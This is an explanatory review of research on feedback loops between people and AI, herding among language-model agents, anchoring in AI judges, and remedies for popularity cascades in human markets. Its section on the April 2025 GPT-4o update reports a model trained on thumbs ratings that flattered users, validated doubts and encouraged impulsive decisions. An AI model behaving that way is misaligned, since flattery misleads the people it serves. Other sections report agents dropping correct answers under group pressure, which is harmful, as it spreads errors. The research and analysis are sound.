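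Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, *λ*₁ the weight the chatbot gives each person's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives the chatbot's. If each person contributes one unit of evidence, each gets back (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ units after one trip round the loop. If this product is above 1, the old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. The earliest measurements then determine the outcome, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong value. If the product is 1 or less, the group converges on the truth.

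With 100 people, lock-in only requires both weights to be slightly above 0.1. The threshold is this low because the chatbot adds up everyone's confidence as if they were all independent. If it gave each person a weight of 0.01, so that the whole group counted as much as one person, lock-in would require *λ*₂ to be above 1, meaning that people would have to trust the chatbot's belief more than their own. Also, a "wrong" value is any value that isn't exactly right. It could still be close to the truth, because early errors partly cancel out in a large group.

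Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, all running GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", the same model with access to all their views, and then revised their own. On every topic the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. In the run about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, their average moved from near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 to about 0.9.

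This shows that such agents can come to agree through conversation, but the researchers told them how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics. The agents may also have drifted towards views that GPT-4.1-Nano already tended to express. If early luck determined which view they settled on, reruns of the same topic from the same starting point should sometimes end at opposite extremes.

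### What the chat logs can identify

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users in WildChat, a year of logs from a website that offered access to OpenAI's models. The logs contain 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. The researchers extracted about 5.4 million concepts and grouped them into a tree, with specific ideas inside broader clusters.

Their main measure of diversity depends on the size of the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts. It is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. A score of 0.5 would mean that every pair shared a cluster of about 2,300 concepts. The main analysis covered only concepts to do with morality, politics or religion.

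On this measure, diversity fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three of the site's version switches that the data allowed to be tested. But for one of the GPT-3.5 versions, only two of the six diversity measures showed a statistically clear downturn, and one pointed upwards.

The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for language, time and how much each person used the site. New versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

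The test compares the slope of the diversity curve just before and just after each switch. Gradual changes, such as people getting used to chatbots, should not bend the curve on that day. The switch dates are when WildChat itself changed versions, usually later than OpenAI's release, so publicity around the release is a less likely cause.

But a bend in the trend when a new version arrived shows at most that something changed at that time. A new version may refuse different requests, attract people with different tasks, or write answers that prompt narrower follow-up questions. Any of these could reduce diversity even if the version had learned nothing from users' beliefs. Two of the three versions also have the same date, 0125, in their names. If the site adopted them at about the same time, a single outside event could have affected the results for both.

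Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that probably came from automated use of the site, but the mix of users could still have changed in other ways. Users could also ask a narrower range of questions without holding a narrower range of beliefs. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and recommend experiments that randomly assign users to different chatbot outputs. To test the whole loop, such an experiment would also have to vary whether the new version was trained on recent users' views.

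### A small bias makes one trip round the loop

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labeled groups "more sad" 65% of the time.

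The classifier exaggerated the bias because it always gave the label with the higher predicted probability. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", the faces provided no useful information, so "sad" was always the best guess and the classifier gave that label every time. When the labels were accurate apart from the same small bias, it didn't exaggerate the bias. A language model that samples answers in proportion to their probability would not exaggerate a bias in this way.

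New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. After each judgement they saw another answer and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot measured the participants' first answers, before they saw the other one, and varied both where the other answers came from and what participants believed about them. Each condition had 50 people:

| Real source of the other answers | Source that participants were told | Rise in "more sad" answers over baseline |
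|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points, which could be chance |

The AI's answers had more influence partly because they were more biased and partly because participants believed they came from an AI. In the first row, people answered "more sad" 61% of the time by the last sixth of the experiment. When they worked alone earlier, they started with a small bias but lost it with practice.

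One pass through the loop therefore doubled a 3-point bias on average and nearly quadrupled it by the end. The researchers did not retrain the classifier on these people's more biased answers, so they did not test whether the bias would keep growing. They also did not test whether it lasted once people stopped seeing the AI's answers.

The same kind of learning can correct mistakes. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted their estimates by only about 2 points. If the next algorithm had copied those people's estimates, most of the bias would have disappeared.

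Glickman and Sharot also tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion. It depicted financial managers as white men 85% of the time. After people saw its pictures, the share of trials in which they chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager rose from 32% to 38%. The share didn't rise in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

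OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Thumbs ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the model's memory of earlier chats sometimes made sycophancy worse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

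The update did well on standard tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had reacted well. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

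This looks much more like one badly weighted reward than runaway feedback. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and neither account describes further training on the flattering model's conversations. As with the goblins, repeating the training with the same rewards would probably have produced a similar result. Users also could not be relied on to correct the flattery, because those in the trial preferred it.

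The episode could still have started a longer loop. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI increased users' trust, preference for it and dependence on it. If people who get used to flattery then rate honest answers lower, each update could make the next set of ratings worse. To test this, researchers could ask people to rate the same pairs of answers before and after months of using a more or less flattering model.

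### Repeated deployment on user feedback

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a rare account, published by Meta, of a real service that went through this loop many times. It covers 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained each new version partly on conversations with earlier ones. Of the eight versions it released after the public launch, seven increased users' engagement in week-long randomised trials.

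The exception was version 12. The reward model rated its responses above the previous version's 71% of the time on prompts from users, but only 44% of the time on prompts from internal testers. Engagement among people who used the service fell by 2.9%, and emoji use rose sharply. The team changed the training data and the annotators' instructions, limited how far the reward model's ratings could rise, and brought emoji use back down.

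Nie and colleagues call this process self-correcting, but the developers made many of the corrections themselves. They also relied mainly on trained annotators for the reward and filtered out comparisons in which the two responses differed too much in length or emoji use. The results are good evidence that repeated deployment need not cause runaway feedback when developers monitor it closely, but weaker evidence about what happens when nobody does.

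Developers who monitor a model also correct only the changes they consider bad. The share of responses with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, and the team counted this as an improvement. If users came to expect a more cheerful model, trials against the previous version would not reveal that change.

Some evidence suggests that annotators' standards changed. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in later live chats only 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. But the responses and topics had changed too, so annotators' tastes may have stayed the same. People's judgements can also change without any influence from AI. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's preferences changed between sessions, and that models trained on their earlier answers often became less accurate over time. A study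 of AI's influence therefore needs a comparison group that doesn't use the AI.

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports a more clearly beneficial loop. Researchers repeatedly trained a small model on selected solutions from its predecessors, and its performance on planning problems more than doubled within five generations. The paper warns that when users do the selecting, their choices act as a hidden reward that developers may find hard to control.

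*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared ways of selecting training examples. Small models shopped for simulated customers by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the average test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week, and the one model that continued for a year stayed near that level. When models judged their own work using customers' comments, they peaked at 52 after about six days and ended the year at 5.

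In another experiment, a separate judge read only the customers' reactions and sometimes mistook polite thanks for success. Two of the five runs reached scores of 55 and 57 after two weeks. The other three had learned from one to three failed purchases on the first night, and their scores then fell to almost zero and never recovered. The runs were not exact parallel worlds, because they had different tasks and customers, but a few early mistakes still distinguished the three that failed from the two that succeeded.

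A stricter judge kept four of five runs close to the best result for two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the lessons were wrong. Kongsilp attributes this to a shortage of lessons, so feedback may need to be plentiful as well as accurate.

The simulated customers' tastes never changed, so these failures came from misleading feedback. Even a judge that reads people correctly can't make up for information they lack. In a customer-service version of the experiment, customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their request, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for.

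## AI agents that see one another's choices

AI agents can also influence one another directly, with no change to their weights. Developers increasingly run language models in groups, where an agent reads what others have answered, scored or recommended before it chooses. Each choice adds to the tally that later agents see, as each download did in the Music Lab.

### A Music Lab for language models

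In October 2026, Farnoosh Hashemi, Shiyu Ji, Joice Chen and Michael Macy published the closest AI counterpart to that experiment, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs so no model could have learned in training which ones were popular. The agents read the songs' titles and lyrics but heard no music.

Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It looked at all 48 titles and picked four songs. It then read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent began.

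Each world contained copies of only one of the 13 models. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing counts in an independent world. In sixteen other worlds per model, with 720 agents each, the agents saw the counts at both stages. Eight of these worlds had weak influence, with the titles in a new random order for every agent. The other eight had strong influence, with the most recommended songs listed first, and the agents were told this in their instructions. In all, 168,480 agents took part.

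The researchers used KL divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty, to measure how far recommendations moved from independent choice. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The recommendations of the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, moved much less than those of the other eight. Under strong influence, the averages imply that a reasoning model's typical recommendation went to a song whose share was about 1.6 times its share under independent choice, compared with about five times for the other models.

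Social influence also made parallel worlds less alike. Two independent groups of 720 agents running the same model divided about 93% of their recommendations in the same way. Under strong influence, this overlap fell to about 63% for reasoning models and 30% for the others. Under strong influence, three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people, but all 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence.

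Hashemi and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting a song's success: its share in the independent world, and its share among the first 30 agents, who made up about 4% of each world. The table gives the correlations, using the whole world's results for independent choice and only the later agents' choices for the first 30:

| | Independent choice, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent choice, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
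|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

The first 30 agents were the better predictor for every model under strong influence, and for every model except GPT-5 under weak influence. Not all of their effect is luck, because early agents also tend to recommend appealing songs. But appeal explains very little for Gemma 3 4B, because later agents reproduced the early ranking almost exactly, and that ranking had little to do with the model's independent choices.

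In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity moved closer to independent choice over time, but this correction did not happen reliably in the agent worlds. That is less worrying for GPT-5, whose popular songs already matched its independent choices fairly well (0.82), than for Gemma 3 4B, whose popular songs matched much less well. Correction might still have appeared in a longer run, although it did appear in human worlds of about the same size.

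### Which models followed the crowd

More capable models were less susceptible to influence. The correlation between divergence and a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmark tests, was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the other models averaged 11, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

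Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four lowered average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75 but reduced unpredictability by only about a sixth. The drop in divergence fits the evidence that people correct a misleading chart by trying the songs for themselves. Lowering the non-reasoning models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are, did not reduce the herding.

The comparison with people is rough. Music Lab visitors listened to songs and downloaded them for themselves, while the agents decided what to recommend to others, and it is more reasonable to use earlier recommendations as evidence for that decision. People could also sample as many songs as they liked, and under weak influence they saw the songs in a grid instead of a list. Only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the difference comes from the agents.

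In the independent condition, people strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, while most models hardly did. This difference probably makes the agents look better than they should, because the strong-influence figures may overstate how far people followed popularity itself.

The agents herded even though they had preferences of their own. Without any counts, their recommendations had an average Gini coefficient of 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people's downloads. Copies of one model tend to like the same songs, but the counts still led them to recommend other songs.

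### When a group overrides its members' preference

The Music Lab study did not measure the agents' response curves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did so for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from cats or dogs to gun control. An agent saw a list of the other agents' current opinions and replied with the one it wanted to support. If *x* is the share of the group that supports an option, this curve fitted almost all the models and pairs:

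*f*(*x*) = ½{1 + tanh[*β*(2*x* − 1 + *h*)]}

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their bias towards the option. With *h* = 0.2, for example, an agent is equally likely to pick either option when 40% of the group supports the one it favours.

This curve has a stable point on the unfavoured option's side only if *β* is above 1 and the size of *h* is less than

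√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

The limit is easier to understand as the strength of preference that agents show when the group is evenly divided:

| Majority-following, *β* | A group can get stuck on the other option if agents in an even split pick their favourite less often than |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 93% |

Suppose *β* is 2 and agents in an evenly divided group pick their favourite 69% of the time. If the other option starts with more than about 72% support, its support will usually grow to about 94% and stay there for a very long time.

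The condition held for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups of 50 agents with 95% on the unfavoured side. The formula correctly predicted for which pairs the groups would stay there and for which they would recover.

They also added agents whose opinions never changed. On a question about gender and biological sex, 35 of these agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 could not change the group's opinion permanently.

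This is good evidence that lock-in can occur among AI agents, but the setting made it likely. The agents saw only short labels such as "globalism" and "nationalism", read no arguments and had no memory of their own earlier opinion, so the list of other agents' opinions was almost the only information they had. The researchers also turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum in the models that offered it.

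Size alone doesn't protect a model from herding. Within each of three model families, the larger model tended to follow the majority more. The Music Lab results show the same pattern within one family, although the result for capable models seems to conflict with it. Gemma 3 27B's popular songs matched its independent choices less well than Gemma 3 12B's did (0.18 against 0.43 under strong influence).

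### Biases that appear only in groups

When no option is better than another, following others can help a group coordinate. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents met in random pairs and each named one of ten letters. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Agents remembered their last five meetings and were not told they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15.

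Some letters won far more often than others, though luck alone would have made every letter equally likely to win. To find out why, the researchers offered agents only Q and M. An agent running Llama 3.1 70B with no history chose M 51% of the time, indistinguishable from an even split. After it had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85% of the time. When it had instead played Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, agents were choosing M more often overall, and successful matches then reinforced the lead.

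This complicates the use of an independent condition as a baseline. Parallel worlds would tend to agree on M, so the outcome isn't an accident, but testing agents individually would not reveal the preference. Such biases also affect how firmly a convention holds. Agents committed to the alternative had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter.

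*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that conventions also formed reliably in other open-weight models. But in those tests, all agents saw the possible names in the same order, which gave them a common starting preference. When each agent saw its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Ashery and colleagues randomised the order from the start, so a shared list order can't explain their result.

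### Resisting bad advice and accepting good advice

On factual questions, agents can correct one another's mistakes as well as spread them. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small models answer questions, see six simulated answers from other agents, and answer again. When all six were wrong, the models abandoned 63% of their correct answers, compared with 16% when the six were divided. When all six were right, the models corrected 52% of their mistakes, compared with 33% when the six were divided.

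The wrong groups therefore had the larger effect, partly because of the baseline. In the divided groups, three of the six gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one. This helped models keep right answers and correct wrong ones, which left less room for a unanimous correct group to improve results. Models also varied widely around the average. Qwen2.5-7B followed almost any unanimous group, whether right or wrong, while Gemma 2 9B seldom changed its answer.

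A larger experiment found that models accepted corrections more often than they gave up correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 models with unanimous groups:

| Questions | Correct answers abandoned for a wrong group's answer | Mistakes corrected after seeing a right group |
|---|---|---|
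| MMLU: general knowledge, multiple choice | 23% | 60% |
| GPQA: difficult science, multiple choice | 55% | 70% |
| SimpleQA: short factual answers | 71% | 94% |

The models followed others most on questions where they were least able to check an answer. That is sensible when the others are independent and well informed, but it lets an early mistake spread.

All five anti-conformity instructions that asked for an immediate answer also made models less willing to accept correct advice, an effect earlier studies had not measured. With the strongest, called Reflection, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Reflection would therefore raise accuracy only if right agents faced wrong groups more than about twice as often as wrong agents faced right groups. A majority of independent, equally able agents is usually right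 more often than any one of them, so Reflection would probably lower accuracy in such a group.

Working through the problem first was the exception. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer, models that did this kept 78% of their correct answers, up from 71%, and accepted 73% of corrections, up from 63%. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing a similar pattern across the three tests, so the result needs confirming on new questions.

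Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made their smaller models less willing to accept corrections, possibly because a model's faulty reasoning stayed in the conversation and kept supporting its first answer. Reasoning helps a model judge advice only if the model can reason correctly about the question.

Adding one correct dissenter to an otherwise wrong group also helped. Models then abandoned 55% of their correct SimpleQA answers, down from 71%. A dissenter that gave a different wrong answer made almost no difference, so breaking the group's unanimity was not enough.

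### Judges that see earlier verdicts

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, and the judge's instructions may still contain earlier grades. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to rate the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the researchers added a note describing the text as a revision and giving a previous score, which they had drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower ratings on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rating fell by 0.7 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.4.

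A general drop like this would not favour whichever answer happened to score well first. That would require the new rating to depend on the earlier one, and the evidence for this is mixed. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave about the same reduced rating whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's rating by about 0.27 points. If each judge saw only the score just before its own, a chance one-point increase in one score would raise the next by 0.27 points and the one after that by 0.07, so the effect would soon fade.

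Judges that sort items into categories can copy the mistake in an earlier label. In data from a company that screens messaging campaigns, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of an earlier classifier's errors when it couldn't see the old label, but only 11% when it could. In another test, showing the model a wrong label led it to repeat that error in 17 of 167 cases it otherwise judged correctly. Warning the model to ignore the old label reduced this copying, but a similar warning did not prevent the drop in numerical ratings. The direct safeguard is to remove earlier verdicts from the judge's input.

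### From a group's choices to a model's weights

None of these experiments trained a model on the agents' choices, so any effect on training is an inference. Raters who compare two responses normally don't see a tally of other raters' choices, but herding could occur if an AI judge sees earlier labels while preparing preference data. A mistake in the first label would then be more likely to survive a second check, and the developer might count the two matching labels as independent agreement.

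Agents' outputs can also become training examples. If a developer used recommendations from one strong-influence world of Gemma 3 4B for supervised fine-tuning, the data would mostly repeat the ranking set by the first 30 agents. The new model would probably learn to favour the same songs even when it saw no counts. A researcher who then used the new model's independent choices to measure the songs' quality would mistake the effects of early chance for quality.

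## What reduced amplification in human studies

The designer of a human market can change how much people see of earlier choices, when they see it, which options they come across, and how much an early lead is worth. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that measured influence rather than tests of a remedy, so it often shows only what a remedy could do.

### Showing less of the count

By Salganik and Watts's figures, visible popularity added about 0.31 to the Gini coefficient in the Music Lab when the site ranked songs by downloads, but only 0.10 when it placed them randomly in a grid, a reduction of two thirds. Unpredictability was also lower with the grid, though this could be chance. Both designs displayed the download counts, so the grid reduced inequality without hiding any information. However, visitors to the grid had to search 48 unfamiliar songs instead of starting from the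 top of a chart.

A site can also weaken the signal by showing exact counts instead of a label that shows only who is ahead. In the data that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed, lock-in was common on the political questions, which used such a label, and absent from van de Rijt's seven questions, which showed exact counts. The topics also differed, so the display is probably only part of the explanation.

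Since 2013, Reddit has let the moderators of each community hide comment scores for up to a day. Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, compared 68 matched communities for programmers and data scientists. Those that hid scores had more comments of both low and high quality, but fewer comments containing code, which takes more effort to write. The researchers had also expected hidden scores to draw attention away from the earliest comments and so lengthen discussions, but they found little or no sign of this.

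Moderators chose the setting themselves, so the communities that hid scores may have differed in other ways. Votes also help determine the order of comments on Reddit, and hiding scores need not change that order. The study measured what people wrote, not whether better comments rose to the top, so it is better evidence about the drawbacks of hiding scores than about the benefits.

Hiding scores briefly would help most if the earliest votes distorted the final score most. Glenski and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, gave Reddit posts a single random vote, sometimes at once and sometimes later. An upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5.2%, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. Immediate upvotes had only a slightly larger effect than delayed ones. Chance votes may therefore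 still distort scores after a site reveals them, although the researchers varied when the vote arrived and not when readers could see the score. Readers also didn't cancel out the false downvotes, whereas readers in Muchnik's earlier trial did.

Vote counts also have a social function. The forum Tildes hid comment vote counts for about a week and then restored them. In the discussion that followed, *Comment vote counts are now visible again*, one user wrote that the site had felt lonelier and less populated without them. This is one person's impression, but a small site may have good reason to worry about seeming empty.

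### Judging before looking

Another approach is to show people others' opinions only after they have formed their own. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions, such as how many murders there had been in Switzerland in 2006. Students in groups of 12 answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the correct one. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question.

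Seeing other people's estimates made the estimates within each group more similar but did not make the combined estimate significantly more accurate. The true value tended to fall nearer the edge of the narrower range, yet people grew more confident.

An identity explains how this can happen. If *x*ᵢ are the estimates, *c* is their average and *θ* is the truth, then

(*c* − *θ*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *θ*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *c*)²

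The last term is the group's diversity. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100, which equals an average individual squared error of 1,500 minus a diversity of 1,400. If everyone then moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 90, 105 and 135. Individual error drops to 450 and diversity to 350, so the group's error is still 100.

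Losing diversity therefore doesn't necessarily make the average worse. The danger is that an outsider who sees three people closely agree may mistake this for independent confirmation.

The choice of summary statistic also matters. Switzerland has 184 people per square kilometre. The students' first estimates had a median of 130 but an average of 2,644, because a few were far too high. Lorenz and colleagues showed the students such averages, which happened to do little harm because most had guessed too low and the inflated figure raised their estimates. With other questions, it could easily have misled them.

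Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) got a more favourable result in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. Students estimated 16 quantities alone, discussed each for 90 seconds in an online chat of 8 to 10 people, and then estimated again. Individual estimates became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who answered twice alone improved on none. Average bonuses for accuracy were $3.71 for those who worked alone and between $4.60 and $4.70 for those who talked.

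The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gürçay and colleagues tested individuals' errors, which can shrink while the group's average stays the same, as in the example above. Their students could also explain their reasons, whereas those in Zurich saw only numbers. The first estimates may also have been distributed differently, and *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reports that this distribution affects whether influence helps.

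In both studies, everyone judged alone before seeing anything from the others. When people vote in turn, early mistakes can spread. In seven of Frey and van de Rijt's eight laboratory sessions, independent voters reached a correct majority more often than people who saw earlier votes, and in the other session the two tied.

How long a site should keep votes hidden depends on how clear the question is. If each person is right with a fixed probability when voting alone, the chance that the hidden votes produce a wrong majority is:

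| Chance that one person is right | After 1 vote | After 15 votes | After 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 21% | 2% |
| 52% | 48% | 44% | 34% |

A short delay before showing the votes is enough for clear questions. For a near-tie, the wrong answer often leads even after 101 hidden votes, and no delay helps if most people are wrong on their own.

Incentives can also make people rely more on their own judgement. In Frey and van de Rijt's online groups of 15, a unanimous count, compared with an even split, multiplied the odds of choosing an answer by about 3.4 under a mixed reward scheme and by about 2.3 when pay depended only on a person's own answers.

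If hiding counts altogether would be unpopular, a site could show people only the counts from their own small group and combine the groups' counts afterwards. *A normative theory of luck* finds that a crowd can be wise as a whole even when its local groups are foolish, provided the network limits how far influence spreads. The Music Lab results give this some support, since averaging over eight worlds removed much of the luck that affected each one. However, people in an unlucky group would still see a misleading chart.

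### Ranking by quality and promoting unknown items

A download count depends on how many people tried a song as well as on how many of them liked it. Dividing downloads by listens separates the two. Suppose that half of all visitors hear the top song and 5% hear a mid-ranked one, roughly as in the Music Lab's ranked list, and that the mid-ranked song is twice as appealing. A thousand visitors would then produce:

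| | Listens | Downloads | Downloads per listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top song | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Mid-ranked song | 50 | 30 | 60% |

Ranking the songs by download rate reverses their order, which ranking by number of downloads would leave unchanged. With the order reversed, the next thousand visitors download the songs 315 times instead of 180. The rate is a fair measure only if popularity doesn't affect people's opinions of a song once they have tried it. Krumme and colleagues found that it didn't in the Music Lab, but it may elsewhere.

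Abeliuk, Van Hentenryck and colleagues studied such rankings in computer simulations of markets like the Music Lab. When the ranking took account of quality, displaying popularity increased total downloads, because the songs that became popular were mostly ones people liked. This suggests that a site could keep displaying popularity counts and change only the order of the songs. But the simulated visitors followed a fixed formula, and real ones might not.

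Download rates are also unreliable at first, and a song that nobody has heard has no rate. After 100 visitors, the mid-ranked song would have had about five listeners, so its estimated rate would typically be off by more than 20 percentage points.

Promoting little-known items at random gives people a chance to try them. Pandey and colleagues proposed in 2005 that search engines should move some little-known pages up their results at random. In their analysis and simulations, a modest amount of randomness improved the results over time, but too much made them worse. The later trial of reserved slots on Google's short-video service is stronger evidence because it involved real viewers, although the videos were chosen selectively rather than at random.

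Random promotion achieves little in a small market. If the Music Lab had given the top place to a random song for one visitor in ten, each song would have gained less than one listener on average in a world of 700 people. Promoting only the songs with the fewest listeners would have been more useful.

### Small boosts for those with nothing

A site or funder can leave the display unchanged and instead help those who have had no early luck. In the Kickstarter trial that varied the size of the gift, a single donation of at most $50 raised the share of projects that later found a backer from 32% to 74%. Four donations raised it only to 87%.

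These figures show why it is better to spread help widely. Suppose a sponsor can make four donations among four new projects. With no help, about 1.3 of the four would find a backer. Giving all four donations to one project would raise this to 1.8, while giving one to each would raise it to 3.0. The second plan produces about three times the increase for the same money, provided that the projects don't compete for the same backers.

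One of the researchers, Soong Moon Kang, drew a similar lesson in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), saying that interventions do far more for people "coming from very little". The trial supports this only indirectly, because all the projects started without funding and it compared larger gifts with smaller ones rather than needy recipients with successful ones.

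The same press release gives figures for the trials with smaller effects. Of the Wikipedia editors given an award, 40% later received another, compared with 31% of the others. Of the petitions given signatures, 66% attracted another, compared with 52% of the others. But van de Rijt and colleagues found only a tiny effect in their later petition trial, so such a boost does not work everywhere.

A boost can also keep people participating. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, studied 22,856 users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They gave randomly chosen new questions one or two anonymous upvotes and left the others alone. Within four weeks, 28.8% of the users given upvotes asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the rest, and 18.4% answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3%. A second upvote had no additional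 effect. The effect on asking had faded by twelve weeks, but the effect on answering had not.

An upvote encourages the person who asked and moves the question up the list, where it is more likely to get an answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that encouragement accounts for most of the increase in asking, while greater visibility explains a substantial part of the increase in answering. If the site upvoted every question, none would move up the list, so probably only the encouragement would remain. First-time users responded no more strongly than experienced ones, which is some evidence against the idea that newcomers benefit most. The researchers lost about a third of their planned sample, mainly because users deleted questions, but the results held up under worst-case assumptions about the missing cases.

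The main drawback of boosts is that they make popularity less informative. They also encourage imitation. Healy points out that people could sell fake early support, although diminishing returns limit what a campaign that already has some support could gain from buying it.

### Grants near the cut-off

Early research grants are much larger boosts, and they go to people who are already ahead. In the Dutch programme, 28% of the narrow winners later became full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers, and the winners also received more funding later. Bol and colleagues suggest hiding past awards from reviewers, telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, and giving smaller grants to more people. They did not test any of these changes, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much the first two could achieve.

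If encouragement led the narrow losers to apply for a mid-career grant as often as the narrow winners, and their success rate stayed the same, about 15% of them would win one instead of 10%. That would reduce the gap from 16 percentage points to 11. If the losers applied no more often than they do now but succeeded as often as winners when they applied, about 18% would win one and the gap would be 8 points.

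Hiding past awards could achieve that second improvement only if reviewers' bias explained the whole difference in success rates. Traag and colleagues found no reliable advantage in review scores for earlier winners across six funders, so the true effect of hiding awards is probably much smaller. Telling people that they narrowly missed seems the better option. It requires almost nothing beyond the time to review the extra applications, though it might discourage those who learn that they were not close.

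Halving the size of each grant would double the number of winners for the same money, including some applicants who now narrowly miss out. Some applicants would still fall just below the cut-off, and research that needs expensive equipment might suffer.

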